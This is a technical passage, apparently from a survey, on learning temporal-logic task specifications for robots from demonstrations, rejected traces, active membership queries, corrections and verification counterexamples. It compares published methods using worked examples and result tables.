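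With prior 3, the learner added orderings that the task did not require. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its best formula required the fork to come before the spoon, a clause that only four demonstrations violated. Adding this clause doubles the weight of each of the other 67, and in the sampled results the four violations did not cancel that gain.

Shah and colleagues classify such an ordering as "extra" rather than incorrect, because a robot that follows it still sets the table properly. That is reasonable for planning, but if the same formula were used to judge other people's work, it would reject four of the acceptable demonstrations it was learned from.

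### Comparing a demonstrator with random actions

Counting clauses gives every clause the same weight, no matter how hard it is to satisfy. Counting traces treats all sequences of propositions as equally likely, although a robot on a large floor may hardly ever reach its goal by accident. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), instead measures how often random actions in the environment would satisfy a rule.

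Let q be the probability that random actions satisfy the rule, and p the probability that the demonstrator does. Under the maximum-entropy principle, we assume as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond p. A demonstration that satisfies the rule is then p/q times as probable as it would be under random actions, and one that violates the rule is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as probable.

If the demonstrator always satisfies the rule and random actions satisfy it one time in eight, each demonstration favors the rule by a factor of 8. If random actions nearly always satisfy the rule, a demonstration provides almost no evidence for it. This is the size principle again, with the environment determining how much a rule excludes.

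Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate p from the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule, so the method tolerates an occasional failed demonstration. The score measures how far p is from q, so by itself it would give a rule and its negation the same value. They therefore exclude any rule that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions do.

They also prove that if several rules are nested inside one another and the same demonstrations satisfy all of them, the narrowest rule always scores at least as well as the others. The score has no length penalty, and nothing else in it would penalize a rule that allowed only the observed demonstrations, so the user has to leave such rules out of the candidates.

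The test used a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. The robot started with the rules that it should avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. The missing rule was that after stepping in water it must visit a drying tile before recharging. From five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules, the method found exactly this rule in about 95 seconds. Because of the result about nested rules, it had to compute q only 172 times. The test covered a single task, with a hand-picked class of rules and demonstrations meant to convey the missing one, so it doesn't show how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

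A later method reintroduces rejected traces by guessing them. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for a recharging tile. If the task were only to avoid lava and recharge, the detour would be surprising, because a more direct path was available.

The algorithm starts with a candidate task and looks for a path whose label, if changed, would make the demonstrations less surprising. Here it can tentatively label the direct path from the water to the recharging tile as a rejected trace. It then looks for a small automaton that fits the tentative labels, uses that as the next candidate, and repeats. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report identifying a task from one or two demonstrations in their experiments with automata.

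This extracts much more information from a demonstration than only checking whether a formula accepts it, but it requires a model of the environment and a planner that can estimate how likely each path would be under each task. The conjectured label also depends on the explanation behind it. If the robot visited the drying tile for a reason unrelated to the task, the direct path would be acceptable and the label would be wrong.

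### A teacher with a favourite order

All these ways of rewarding specificity assume that a behaviour the demonstrator never shows is probably not allowed. This inference is sound when the demonstrator draws from all the acceptable runs, but it can fail badly when the demonstrator habitually favours some of them.

Suppose the task is to visit places A and B in either order, F a ∧ F b, and a teacher always visits A first. A longer formula adds the clause ¬b U a, which requires that order. Every demonstration satisfies both formulas, but in the model of Shah and colleagues each one doubles the odds in favour of the longer formula, because it has three clauses and the target has two. A learner that started out 100 to 1 against the longer formula would favour it after seven demonstrations, and after ten the odds would have shifted by a factor of 1,024.

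This confidence would be justified if the teacher had chosen the order by tossing a coin. All ten demonstrations would then visit A first only once in 1,024 times, and usually a visit to B first would turn up early and count heavily against the rival. If the teacher always visits A first out of habit, all ten demonstrations are certain to show that order, and further demonstrations make the error worse.

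The same arithmetic helps explain why ten demonstrations could be enough in the synthetic scenario with five places and no required order. Five places form ten pairs. If all orders are equally likely, a given pair appears in the same order in all ten demonstrations with probability 2/2¹⁰, so the expected number of misleading pairs is about 0.02. With five demonstrations, it would be about 0.6.

The researchers generated those demonstrations with a program. Roy and colleagues and Göbl also generated their traces from known rules in the tests that had a right answer. None of these tests reproduces the habits of a human teacher. The dinner-table demonstrations do involve human habits, and from them the learner picked up a regular order for the fork and spoon that was not part of the task. The plates and bowl also appeared in a regular order, but the task required that order.

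Rejected traces would not correct the mistake about A and B, because the rival formula is stricter than the target and so also rejects them. In the model that Shah and colleagues use for both labels, each rejected trace multiplies the rival's odds by 6/7, so it would take 45 of them to offset ten one-sided demonstrations. Even this effect arises only because the model slightly favours shorter formulas, since none of the traces shows anything about the order of A and B.

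The likelihood that ignores complexity avoids this error because it leaves the odds unchanged. But a learner using it would also learn nothing from the ten demonstrations if the order were required. A teacher who must visit A first and one who just likes to would produce the same accepted traces. No preference for short or specific formulas can distinguish these teachers, but a label for one run that visits B first would.

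## Tests in which the learner chooses which traces to have labelled

A learner that sees only runs in which the robot visits A before B can't tell whether the task requires that order, but it could find out by asking about one run in which the robot visits B first. Most research on learners that ask questions uses two kinds of query from Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata. In a membership query, the learner asks the teacher whether a particular trace is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether its current formula is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must reply with a counterexample, which is a trace that the formula classifies incorrectly.

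To answer a membership query, the teacher only has to judge one run, which people can do without ever having seen a temporal formula. An equivalence query is much harder to answer. Suppose the task is to reach the goal and never enter wet floor, and the learner proposes ¬w U g. The teacher has to notice that this formula allows the robot to enter wet floor after reaching the goal, and then write down a run that shows this, such as {g}{w}. Someone who can do this reliably could probably have written F g ∧ G ¬w without help.

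Angluin's algorithm led to a large literature on learning automata, but in 2022 Fortin and colleagues found hardly any work on active learning of temporal formulas. Bartocci, Mateis and Nesterini note in their survey of methods for learning signal temporal logic that active learning requires a teacher, which isn't always available. In experiments, the teacher is often a program with access to the target formula.

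### Counterexamples from a program that knows the target

*Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) describes a learner that asks only equivalence queries. It starts with no labelled traces. A SAT solver finds a smallest LTLf formula that fits the labels so far, and the learner proposes it. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds that trace and its label to the sample and calls the solver again. Each counterexample rules out at least the current formula, and the learner receives a negative example only when that formula wrongly accepts it.

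The teacher in their tests is a program that compares the proposed formula with the target. It looks for traces that the target accepts and the proposal rejects, or vice versa. If both kinds exist, it picks one kind at random. It then finds a short counterexample by searching an automaton breadth-first.

Unusually for this field, Camacho and McIlraith counted the accepted and rejected counterexamples separately:

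| Target | Meaning | Accepted traces | Rejected traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p | p at the next step | 1 | 4 |
| p ∧ X q | p now and q at the next step | 2 | 5 |
| X(p ∧ q) | p and q together at the next step | 5 | 5 |
| N(p ∧ q) | The same, if there is a next step | 5 | 6 |
| p U q | p until q | 3 | 4 |
| p R q | q up to and including the first p, or to the end if p never holds | 3 | 3 |

The learner used 19 accepted and 27 rejected traces in total. These counts do not show how many of each it needed, because the split depends partly on the teacher's random choices. With so few traces, the larger number of rejected ones could also be due to chance.

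The totals of 5 to 11 traces per formula are small compared with the 22 to 42 traces in the smallest sets of examples that identify the automata for the same six languages. With three propositions, each step can take eight forms, and an automaton needs a separate transition for each of them in every state. A formula such as X p leaves out the propositions that don't matter.

Camacho and McIlraith also tried longer formulas, up to size 11. The number of counterexamples grew roughly in proportion to formula size, although their proof guarantees only an exponential bound. Computing time was the bigger obstacle and rose sharply above size 8.

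A running system can also act as the teacher. In *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Linard and Tumova, 2020), the learner generates signals, such as a robot's position over time, and queries the system under test about them. Roy and Huang describe the learner as a decision tree that grows as labels arrive. It measures the distance between its current formula and the target instead of making a yes-or-no equivalence query, and it obtains a labelled counterexample if the two differ. The formulas converged in case studies based on mobile-robot navigation, but Roy and Huang note there is no proof that they always will.

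Since the labels come from the system, the learned formula describes the rule the system enforces, including any mistakes in it. Such a formula is useful for documenting an existing controller, but less useful for deciding how a new one should behave.

*STL Satisfaction Visualization for Temporal Logic Inference* is a proposal for a KTH master's thesis that Linard co-supervised. The learner would show a human expert generated signals, some that satisfy its formula and some that violate it, and the expert would judge them. It would also draw the whole region of signals that the formula allows. Judging that drawing amounts to answering an equivalence query without having to read the formula.

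### Rejected traces derived from one demonstration

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, ask less of the teacher. Their tool, LtlTalk, controls a simulated robot on a grid of wet and dry tiles that hold coloured items. The user types a command and steers the robot through the task once. Gavran and colleagues don't ask for failed runs because, they say, users find it confusing to show how not to do a task. The tool derives its first rejected traces from two assumptions about the demonstration:

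- The user stops as soon as the task is done. Every version of the run that ends earlier therefore counts as rejected.
- The user picks up nothing unnecessary. The same run with fewer items picked up therefore also counts as rejected.

A solver then looks for a handful of formulas that fit the demonstration and the derived rejections, preferring short formulas and ones that match the words of the command. For the command "take one red item from 7,4", the candidates include these four:

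1. Pick one red item at (7,4).
2. Pick one item of any colour there.
3. Pick every red item there.
4. Cross a wet tile, then pick every red item there.

To choose among the candidates, LtlTalk constructs a small world and a short run that satisfies one candidate but not another, and shows the run as an animation. In the first run, the robot picks up a green triangle. The user rejects this, which eliminates the second candidate. In the next run, the robot stays on dry tiles and takes one of two red items. The user accepts this, which eliminates the third and fourth candidates and leaves the right one.

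Gavran and colleagues wrote ten tasks and ran the tool five times on each, with five candidates per run and a limit of four distinct subformulas. They also took away parts of the method to see how much each contributed:

| Version | Runs that found the target, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 38 |
| No questions, taking the top-ranked candidate | 15 |
| No use of the words in the command | 9 |
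| No rejections derived from stopping early | 16 |

The last row is close to a controlled test of the effect of rejected traces, since the tasks, the demonstrations and the number of candidates stayed the same. Without the derived rejections, the tool found the target in fewer than half as many runs, even though it asked slightly more questions (2.7 on average, against 2.4). The questions can only distinguish between the five candidates, so they can't help when all five are wrong. With the full method, the target was among the first five candidates in 38 runs, and the questions identified it in all 38.

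The assumption that a run stopped early should be rejected suits only some tasks. LtlTalk handles tasks that stay done once completed, such as fetching an item. For G ¬w, "never enter wet floor", every shortened version of an acceptable run is also acceptable, so labelling the shortened runs as rejected would eliminate the correct rule. The rule F g ∧ G ¬w also falls outside the tool's scope, because a robot that has reached its goal can still walk onto wet floor.

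Ten of the full method's twelve failures were runs on two tasks whose formulas have five subformulas, one more than the limit. With a limit of five, the tool recovered the formula for one of these tasks. The other task was to get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1), in either order. The demonstration had to visit one place first, and the tool returned a formula that required that order. When Gavran and colleagues supplied a second demonstration, the tool found the correct formula.

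### Comparing the current formula with every rival

If the target is missing from a short list of candidates, no number of questions will find it. Roy and Huang avoid this by keeping every consistent formula up to a size limit. Their learner never asks an equivalence query. It works as follows:

1. The teacher labels ten traces, which the learner draws at random.
2. The learner enumerates formulas from small to large and keeps those that fit the labels. These form the version space, and the smallest becomes the current formula.
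3. The learner picks another formula from the version space, called the rival, and searches for a shortest trace on which the rival and the current formula disagree.
4. If there is no such trace, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking anything.
5. Otherwise, the teacher labels the trace, and the learner deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. If the current formula is among them, the rival replaces it.
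6. The learner repeats steps 3 to 5 until no remaining formula differs from the current one, then moves on to the next size.

In step 3, the learner first checks a stored pool of up to 5,000 short traces. If none of them separates the two formulas, it uses formula progression, which reads a trace one step at a time and rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, if neither a nor b holds at a step, a U b becomes "false", because a failed before b held. If only a holds, a U b stays the same. If b holds, it becomes "true".

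When the trace ends, an unmet F or U counts as a violation, and an unviolated G counts as satisfied. To compare two formulas, the learner progresses both along the same traces, shortest first, until it finds a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. The search always ends because only finitely many pairs of rewritten formulas can occur, though in the worst case the number of pairs is doubly exponential in the size of the formulas.

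In one round for the service robot, which picks up objects (p) and delivers them (d), the learner's current formula is G(p → F X d), which only requires some later delivery after every pickup. The rival formula is the target, G(p → X(¬p U d)), which also requires that no other pickup happen in between.

| Steps read | What the current formula still requires | What the rival still requires | Verdict if the trace ends here |
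|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | A delivery | A delivery before any other pickup | Both reject |
| {p}{p} | A delivery | It has already failed | Both reject |
| {p}{p}{d} | Nothing more | It has already failed | Only the current formula accepts |

The learner therefore asks about {p}{p}{d}. The user rejects it, and the learner deletes every formula that accepts the trace, including the current one. The looser formula has six symbols and the target has seven, so neither more accepted traces nor a length penalty would have removed the looser one.

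That run began with two labelled traces, {p}{d} accepted and {p,d} rejected. It reached the target after 16 labels in total, with one hint from the user. Without the hint, it took 20.

### How many labels the learner used

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, the learner could ask about any sequence of three propositions. The other 16 belong to four simulated environments, where it could ask only about traces that the environment allows. The environments are an office with coffee, mail and plants; a taxi that carries a passenger; and two small layouts in which an agent needs a key to open a door. A program labelled each trace by evaluating the target formula on it, so every label was correct. Each version of the learner ran five times per target, for a total of 100 runs with unrestricted traces and 80 in the environments.

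When the learner compared all rivals, it identified the target in every run. It used an average of 16.2 labels for free traces and 12.5 in environments, including the ten initial labels. On free traces, the average rose from 10.6 labels for targets of size 2 to 20.9 for targets of size 7, and the longest run used 32.

For the largest targets, about 21 labelled traces, half of them chosen at random, were enough to find a formula equivalent to the target among up to 5.1 million candidates. The general bound requires about 370 random traces for a class of this size, but it is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer might have been enough for these targets.

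Roy and Huang subtract the ten initial traces and report an average of 6.2 further labels per run for free traces and 2.5 in environments. The second figure looks too low. Some runs in environments used only five labels altogether, which is possible only if the ten initial traces included repeats that the count leaves out, so subtracting ten removes too many.

An environment also changes which answers count as correct. In the taxi simulation, a delivery is impossible without a pickup, so F(p ∧ F g), "pick up the passenger and then deliver", and F g, "deliver", agree on every possible run. The experiment therefore counts the looser formula, F g, as a success. If someone later used F g to check a system that could record a delivery without a pickup, it would accept runs that the user meant to forbid. In environments, the learner returned the target formula itself in only 30 of the 80 learning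 runs, compared with 85 of 100 on free traces.

### Stopping after three rivals

When the learner compares the current formula with every rival, it checks many that are just rewritings of the current one. It discarded 12 to 20 of these per run on free traces and about 300 per run in environments. Roy and Huang therefore also tried a shortcut that compares the current formula with only the first three rivals on the list. If none of the three leads to a question, the learner stops searching at that formula size. This shortcut makes the order of the list matter a great deal.

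| Order of rivals | Free traces: successes out of 100 | Environments: successes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 92 | 40 |
| Closest in behaviour first | 64 | 40 |
| Farthest in behaviour first | 100 | 41 |
| Most even split of the version space first | 100 | 64 |

The closest rivals are the hardest to tell apart from the current formula, but they are often equivalent to it. If they come first, the learner often finds no trace to ask about and stops while different formulas remain. In environments, this happens with most orders. In the office, for instance, a formula that requires the robot to start on a marked square is false on every possible trace, and there are many ways to write a formula that is always false. With the smallest rivals first, only 5 of 35 office runs succeeded. When the learner compared all rivals, the order changed the average number of labels by no more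 than 3%.

A standard way to approximate an equivalence query is to test the final formula on random traces and treat any disagreement as a counterexample. Roy and Huang tried this on the wrong formulas that the shortcut had left, 44 on free traces and the 135 in environments mentioned earlier. On free traces, 30 tests exposed 38 of the 44 errors, and 60 tests exposed them all. In environments, 300 tests exposed only 21 of the 135, because most of the errors were too rare for random runs to reveal. The tests exposed all 15 errors in the key-and-door layouts, but only 6 of 105 in the office and none of the 15 in the taxi simulation.

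Traces chosen by the learner work much better than random ones. Comparing all rival formulas took only 2 to 4 more labels per run in environments than the shortcut did, and it left no wrong formulas. If labels are hard to get, those few extra labels are a far better use of effort than 300 random tests. However, the learner needs an exact model of the environment to find these traces.

### Hints in ordinary language

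A label marks a run as unacceptable without giving the reason. Roy and Huang therefore let the learner ask for hints at two levels. At the first, the teacher names the type of problem, such as a missing event, an unwanted event or events in the wrong order. At the second, the teacher states a requirement, for example that every pickup must be followed by a delivery, and the learner receives it as a formula. The experiments take the translation from words to formula as given.

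The learner can use a hint to rank formulas or to prune them. If it ranks them, it moves the formulas that match the hint to the front of the list but keeps all the others. If it prunes them, it first searches only the matching formulas, and tries the rest only if no matching formula fits the labels.

Correct first-level hints barely changed the number of labels when the learner used them for ranking. When it used them for pruning, the average fell from 16.2 to 14.6 labels on free traces (10%) and from 12.5 to 10.5 in environments (16%). Second-level hints saved about two labels per run on the targets that had them.

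The gain is surprisingly small, because a stated requirement excludes as many traces as an unlimited number of negative examples would. For example, "Every pickup must be followed by a delivery" rules out every run with an undelivered pickup. The learner's own questions were probably already eliminating most of those loose formulas, so the hint removed few others.

The learner still identified every target when it used wrong hints to rank formulas. When it used them to prune formulas, it often missed the target, even if it compared all the remaining candidates. With wrong first-level hints, success fell to 74% on free traces and 54% in environments, and with wrong second-level hints it fell to 58% on free traces. The learner can miss the target because a wrong formula that matches the hint may fit all the labels, and the search then never widens to include the target.

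Some of these failures are technicalities. In one, the target was G F a, the wrong hint was F a, and the learner returned F G a. Over finite traces, the target and the returned formula disagree only on the empty trace. Even so, ranking is the safer default, because saving one or two labels isn't worth the risk of losing the target unless the teacher is very sure of the hint.

### Wrong labels and unknown formula sizes

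The method depends on correct labels, which the simulated teacher always gave. The learner permanently deletes every formula that disagrees with a label, so a single wrong label deletes the target. If a person mislabelled each trace independently with probability 5%, all 16 labels would be right in only 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, of runs, and the rest would lose the target. At an error rate of 1%, about 15% of runs would lose it. The learner might detect the error if no formula were left, but otherwise it would return a wrong formula that fits all the labels. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and human users to future work, though Shah and colleagues have put a robot's queries to people.

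The learner also had a close upper bound on the size of the target, because the size limit in each run was one more than that size. A limit that is too low excludes the target, as happened to LtlTalk on its two larger tasks, but a generous limit takes a lot of time and memory. The learner took about 8 seconds per run with a limit of 8, while one run with a limit of 9 took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

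A learner can spend much of its effort confirming an answer it already has. Roy and Huang also built a version that uses a SAT solver and doesn't store the formulas. On targets of size 7 with limits of 9 and 10, it finished only 2 of 16 runs within ten minutes, although its current formula was already correct in all 16. It spent the remaining time ruling out different encodings of the same formulas.

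Roy and Huang report only the total number of labels, which is the main gap in the evidence on how many rejected traces a learner needs. An average of 16.2 labels could include three rejections or thirteen. Their code and experiments are public, so anyone could rerun the tests and count acceptances and rejections separately.

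## Rejected traces from failures, corrections and verification tools

A learner that chooses its own questions needs few labels, but someone has to be there to answer. Rejected traces also arise without this questioning, when systems log their failures, people redo runs that went wrong, or testing tools search for violations. A skilled demonstrator who takes a long route also implies that something was wrong with the shorter one. These labels don't all establish the same thing, and some of the traces turn out to be accepted.

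### Failed runs in system logs

The cheapest source is a log that already contains failures. Ielo, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Towards ILP-based LTLf passive learning*, describe a conveyor belt that records one trace per production cycle:

| Trace | Cycle |
|---|---|
| {start}{active}{detected}{inactive}{stop} | Normal |
| {start}{active}{detected}{stop} | Normal |
| {start}{active}{stop} | Anomalous |
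| {start}{stop}{active} | Anomalous |

The sensor switches on at "active", and "detected" means it has found a product. The only obvious fault in the third cycle is that no product appears. The fourth has two, because no product appears and the belt stops before the sensor comes on.

The formula F detected fits all four labels, and no other formula of at most two symbols does. It places no condition on when the belt stops, so it accepts {start}{stop}{active}{detected}. The fourth cycle broke two requirements, and either violation is enough to explain its label. The formula would have to include the second requirement only if the log also contained a cycle that detects a product but still stops too early.

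Ielo and colleagues suggest a fuller rule, in which the sensor stays active until it detects a product and the belt eventually stops. The formula needs an X before the until, because the sensor is still off at the first step and the printed version therefore rejects both normal cycles. With that change, the rule excludes the early stop. But F detected fits the four labels equally well, so only someone who knows about conveyor belts would have a reason to prefer the longer rule. On benchmark traces of attacks on cellular networks, Ielo and colleagues report that their learner can outperform the solver-based tool SySLite in efficiency.

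Process mining, which reconstructs business processes from event logs, has similar data. Chesani, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2021) point out in *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* that most methods in this field treat the log as a single class of examples. Their own method uses two classes, normal executions and traces that count as "stranger" behaviours in the domain.

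A deviant trace may still be allowed, though. For example, an insurance claim may pass through the offices in an odd order and still be handled properly. If an analyst labels unusual cases as rejected, the learned formula will describe what usually happens, which may be stricter than what the rules require.

Negative examples can also come from runs that followed a different strategy, whether or not they failed. In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) sorted the runs of a pusher robot into four strategies. To describe one strategy, they used 150 of its runs as accepted traces and 150 runs of the other strategies as rejected ones. The resulting formula distinguishes that strategy from the others, so a run that violates it may still have completed the task successfully.

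### Counterexamples from simulators and model checkers

Engineers can also search for violations before anything fails in use. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, start from a simulation model of a controller and the machine it controls. An engineer supplies a template in signal temporal logic with some numbers left blank. For an automatic transmission, one template is G(speed < π₁) ∧ G(rpm < π₂). The algorithm then repeats three steps:

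1. It fills in the tightest numbers that every simulated trace so far satisfies.
2. It searches for an input that makes the model violate the resulting formula.
3. If it finds one, it adds the new trace to the collection and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops and returns the formula.

The search in step 2 minimises a score that measures how far a trace is from violating the formula. For "the speed never exceeds 120", the score is 120 minus the highest speed in the trace, so a negative score means a violation. The tool starts from random inputs and adjusts each one to lower the score. For the transmission, the loop ended at 155.5 miles per hour and 4,857 revolutions per minute.

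Each trace from step 2 is a counterexample but not a rejected trace, because the next formula has to accept it. When the tool finds that the car can go faster than the current limit, it raises the limit. The method combines a preference for specific formulas with an active search for runs that the formula wrongly excludes, and nothing in the loop could show that 155 miles per hour is too fast.

If a system is correct, all its runs are accepted traces, which can never eliminate a formula for being too permissive. This limits any tool that compares a candidate formula with a working system, including a model checker, which explores every behaviour of a model instead of sampling some.

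If the system has a bug, the same kind of counterexample may be a real failure, and the tool can't distinguish the two cases. This happened with a prototype controller for the airflow in a diesel engine, a model of more than 4,000 blocks. Jin and colleagues first looked for a limit on how far the intake pressure overshoots. The search refuted seven candidate limits and failed to refute the eighth, after 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

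They then looked for the settling time, the point after which the pressure stays close to its reference value. After four rounds, the settling time had moved almost to the end of the simulation, and the error was still above the tolerance. The algorithm had been loosening the requirement to allow for a pressure that kept oscillating. The designers looked at the trace, which the algorithm had accepted, and rejected it after confirming a real bug caused by a wrong value in a lookup table.

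An existing requirement can replace the human judge. If engineers already have a formula for part of the task, any run that violates it is also a rejected trace for the whole task. The deadlocked run that Zhang and colleagues used for the two processes is an example, since one can tell that a deadlock is wrong without knowing the full rule. *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification* (Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues, 2016) proposes using mining and checking together for car software, and gives the example of an issue in a sensor calibration module.

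A partial requirement can also make rejected traces unnecessary. In an example from *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025), an underwater robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish without touching the coral. The user states the safety rule in advance, and the learner enforces it while building an automaton from demonstrations. Like a correct hint to Roy and Huang's learner, the rule excludes all the runs that break it at once.

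When a simulator finds no counterexample, the result is weak evidence for the formula because it depends on how thorough the search was. For example, Jin and colleagues looked for the shortest time that the transmission stays in second gear. The score gives this search little guidance because it stays flat until the gear changes.

| Random starting inputs | Simulations | Shortest stay in second gear |
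|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.137 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.059 s |

The first search would have led to a requirement about 18 times too strict for the behaviour that the third one found.

### Corrections

After the designers repaired the diesel controller, its pressure settled as it should. The runs before and after the repair form a correction, in which people reject the first and accept the second. People can also correct a robot's run by redoing the part that went wrong.

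Corrections are useful because the original and corrected traces are usually similar. Suppose the robot's run was {}{w}{g}, with wet floor at the second step, and a person changes it to {}{}{g}. The traces differ only in w, so any formula that rejects the first and accepts the second must mention w. This one correction therefore eliminates F g and every other formula that concerns only g, however long. An unpaired failure such as {w}{} eliminates far fewer formulas. The robot crosses wet floor but also never reaches g, so F g is consistent with the rejection even though it doesn't mention w.

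The pair shows which fact mattered but not how far the rule extends. The formulas that fit include G ¬w, ¬w U g, and ¬X w, which bans wet floor only at the second step. A second correction, from {}{g}{w} to {}{g}{}, rules out the last two because both accept the run that ends on wet floor.

All this assumes that the original run was unacceptable, but a correction may show only that the person preferred another run. In the earlier task of visiting A and B in either order, suppose the robot visits A first and a person who prefers the other order changes {a}{b} to {b}{a}. If the learner records the original as rejected, it eliminates the correct rule, F a ∧ F b.

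Corrections may also change several things at once. When the diesel designers fixed the lookup table, they also removed about a quarter of the model's blocks to save computing time, so any difference between the old and new runs could come from either change. A learner that compares the two runs might treat a side effect of removing the blocks as part of the requirement. Undoing the changes one at a time would separate their effects, but each intermediate run would need its own label.

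### Cheaper runs that a demonstrator passed over

Even a successful demonstration can imply that some other run is unacceptable. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator obeys the rule while trying to keep some cost low, such as the length of the path. The demonstrator doesn't have to be perfect. If c* is the cost of the cheapest acceptable run, the demonstration's cost c can be up to a known fraction δ higher:

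c ≤ (1 + δ) · c*, and therefore c* ≥ c / (1 + δ).

Any physically possible run with a cost below c/(1 + δ) must violate the rule, because every acceptable run has a cost of at least that much. For example, if a demonstration has a cost of 17 and δ is 0.7, every acceptable run has a cost of at least 10. A run with a cost of 9 is therefore a rejected trace, even though nobody has performed or judged it.

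The learner proposes a shortest formula that fits the demonstrations, then searches for a run that satisfies the formula at a cost below the threshold. If it finds one, it adds that run as a rejected trace and proposes another formula. The rejected label follows from the assumption about cost. The demonstration-informed search by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also labels runs that nobody performed, but only tentatively.

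Chou and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that prepares a drink. The arm has to press a button on the tap to fill a cup, then grasp the cup, then take it to the customer, keeping the cup level once it has grasped it. They recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality and set δ to 0.7. The learner needed three rounds of about half an hour each:

1. The first formula let the arm visit the button and the cup in either order, and required the level pose only from the customer onwards. Cheaper runs that tilted the cup or fetched it before filling it ruled this out.
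2. The second formula required the level pose from the cup onwards but still allowed either order. A cheaper run that fetched the cup first ruled this out.
3. The third formula was the intended rule.

Both demonstrations also passed through a region where the robot could have handed over the cup, but the learned formula doesn't include it. Passing through the region added nothing to the cost, so the demonstrations gave no reason to think the task required it. A learner that rewards every regularity might have included it, as the dinner-table learner included the order of the fork and spoon.

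For the same reason, the method can't detect a requirement that the shortest route would satisfy anyway. In another test, a robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order. On one floor plan, the shortest route passed the coffee machine before the goal, so the learner missed that part of the order. On a second floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, and a run that went to the goal first would have been shorter. With both demonstrations, the learner found this shorter run, counted it as rejected and recovered the full rule.

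The labels can be wrong if δ is too small. Suppose the demonstration that costs 17 came from someone who could have done the task for 10, but the learner assumes that δ is 0.2. The threshold rises to about 14.2, and the learner rejects the acceptable run that costs 10. A teacher who always visits A before B out of habit causes the same error whenever that order costs more than δ allows for. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations, but a habit would appear in all of them. A larger δ is safer, but it lets the learner reject fewer runs.

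### When a label is wrong

An edit made for style or a δ that is too low leads to a false rejection, which is an acceptable run labeled "reject". An exact learner, such as Roy and Huang's, keeps only formulas that fit every label, so it would then discard the target formula.

In the goal-and-wet-floor example, the accepted traces are {}{g}, {g} and {g}{}, and the rejected ones are {w}{g}, {}{} and {g}{w}. If someone also rejects {}{}{g} by mistake, the learner discards the target formula F g ∧ G ¬w, because it accepts this trace. The formula (g ∨ X g) ∧ G ¬w still fits all seven labels, so the learner may return a rule with a two-step deadline that nobody wanted. A false acceptance usually leads to a rule that is too loose. If someone had accepted {g}{w} in the original six traces, ¬w U g would have fitted all six labels.

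*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) allows the learned formula to contradict some labels. It keeps Neider and Gavran's encoding but replaces the SAT solver with a MaxSAT solver, which accepts both hard and soft constraints. The hard constraints must hold, and they ensure that the solution describes a real formula and evaluates it correctly on each trace. The labels become soft constraints, each with a weight of one divided by the number of traces, and the solver satisfies as much of the total weight as it can. The learner increases the formula size until it finds a formula that misclassifies at most a share κ of the sample.

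To test this, they generated 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 traces from common rule patterns, then made a copy of each sample with up to 5% of the labels flipped. Each run was limited to 900 seconds.

| Learner | Timeouts, correct labels | Timeouts, flipped labels | Average size, correct labels | Average size, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1% | 47 | 130 | 3.47 | 4.89 |
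| MaxSAT, κ = 5% | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 10% | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |

The exact learner does worse because it has to find a formula that also fits the mislabeled traces. Such a formula is usually longer, and the search time grows steeply with length. A tolerance of 10% avoids most of this added length and time. However, Gaglione and colleagues report running times and formula sizes, not how often the learner recovered the original rule. A shorter formula is not always better, because with κ = 10% the learner can ignore one label in ten, even if that label is correct.

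Like the error bound for random traces, such a tolerance can hide rare failures. If rejected traces make up 5% of the sample and κ is 5%, the formula "true" satisfies the tolerance. If 4% of the sample consists of runs that reach the goal and then walk onto wet floor, the learner can return ¬w U g.

Gaglione and colleagues address the opposite case, a shortage of accepted traces, in a second algorithm, which builds decision trees. With one accepted trace and 99 rejected ones, "false" classifies 99% of the sample correctly. They therefore give the accepted and rejected traces half the total weight each, so that "true" and "false" both score 50%. But if a sample has only ten rejected traces, each carries 5% of the weight, and one false rejection uses up a 5% tolerance.

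No tolerance works well for very small samples. In the example with seven labels, the target formula agrees with six, so a tolerance of one error in seven makes it eligible again. The same tolerance admits g ∧ G ¬w, which requires the robot to start at the goal. This formula misclassifies only the trace {}{g} and is shorter than the target, so the learner will not return the target.

### When the recording is wrong

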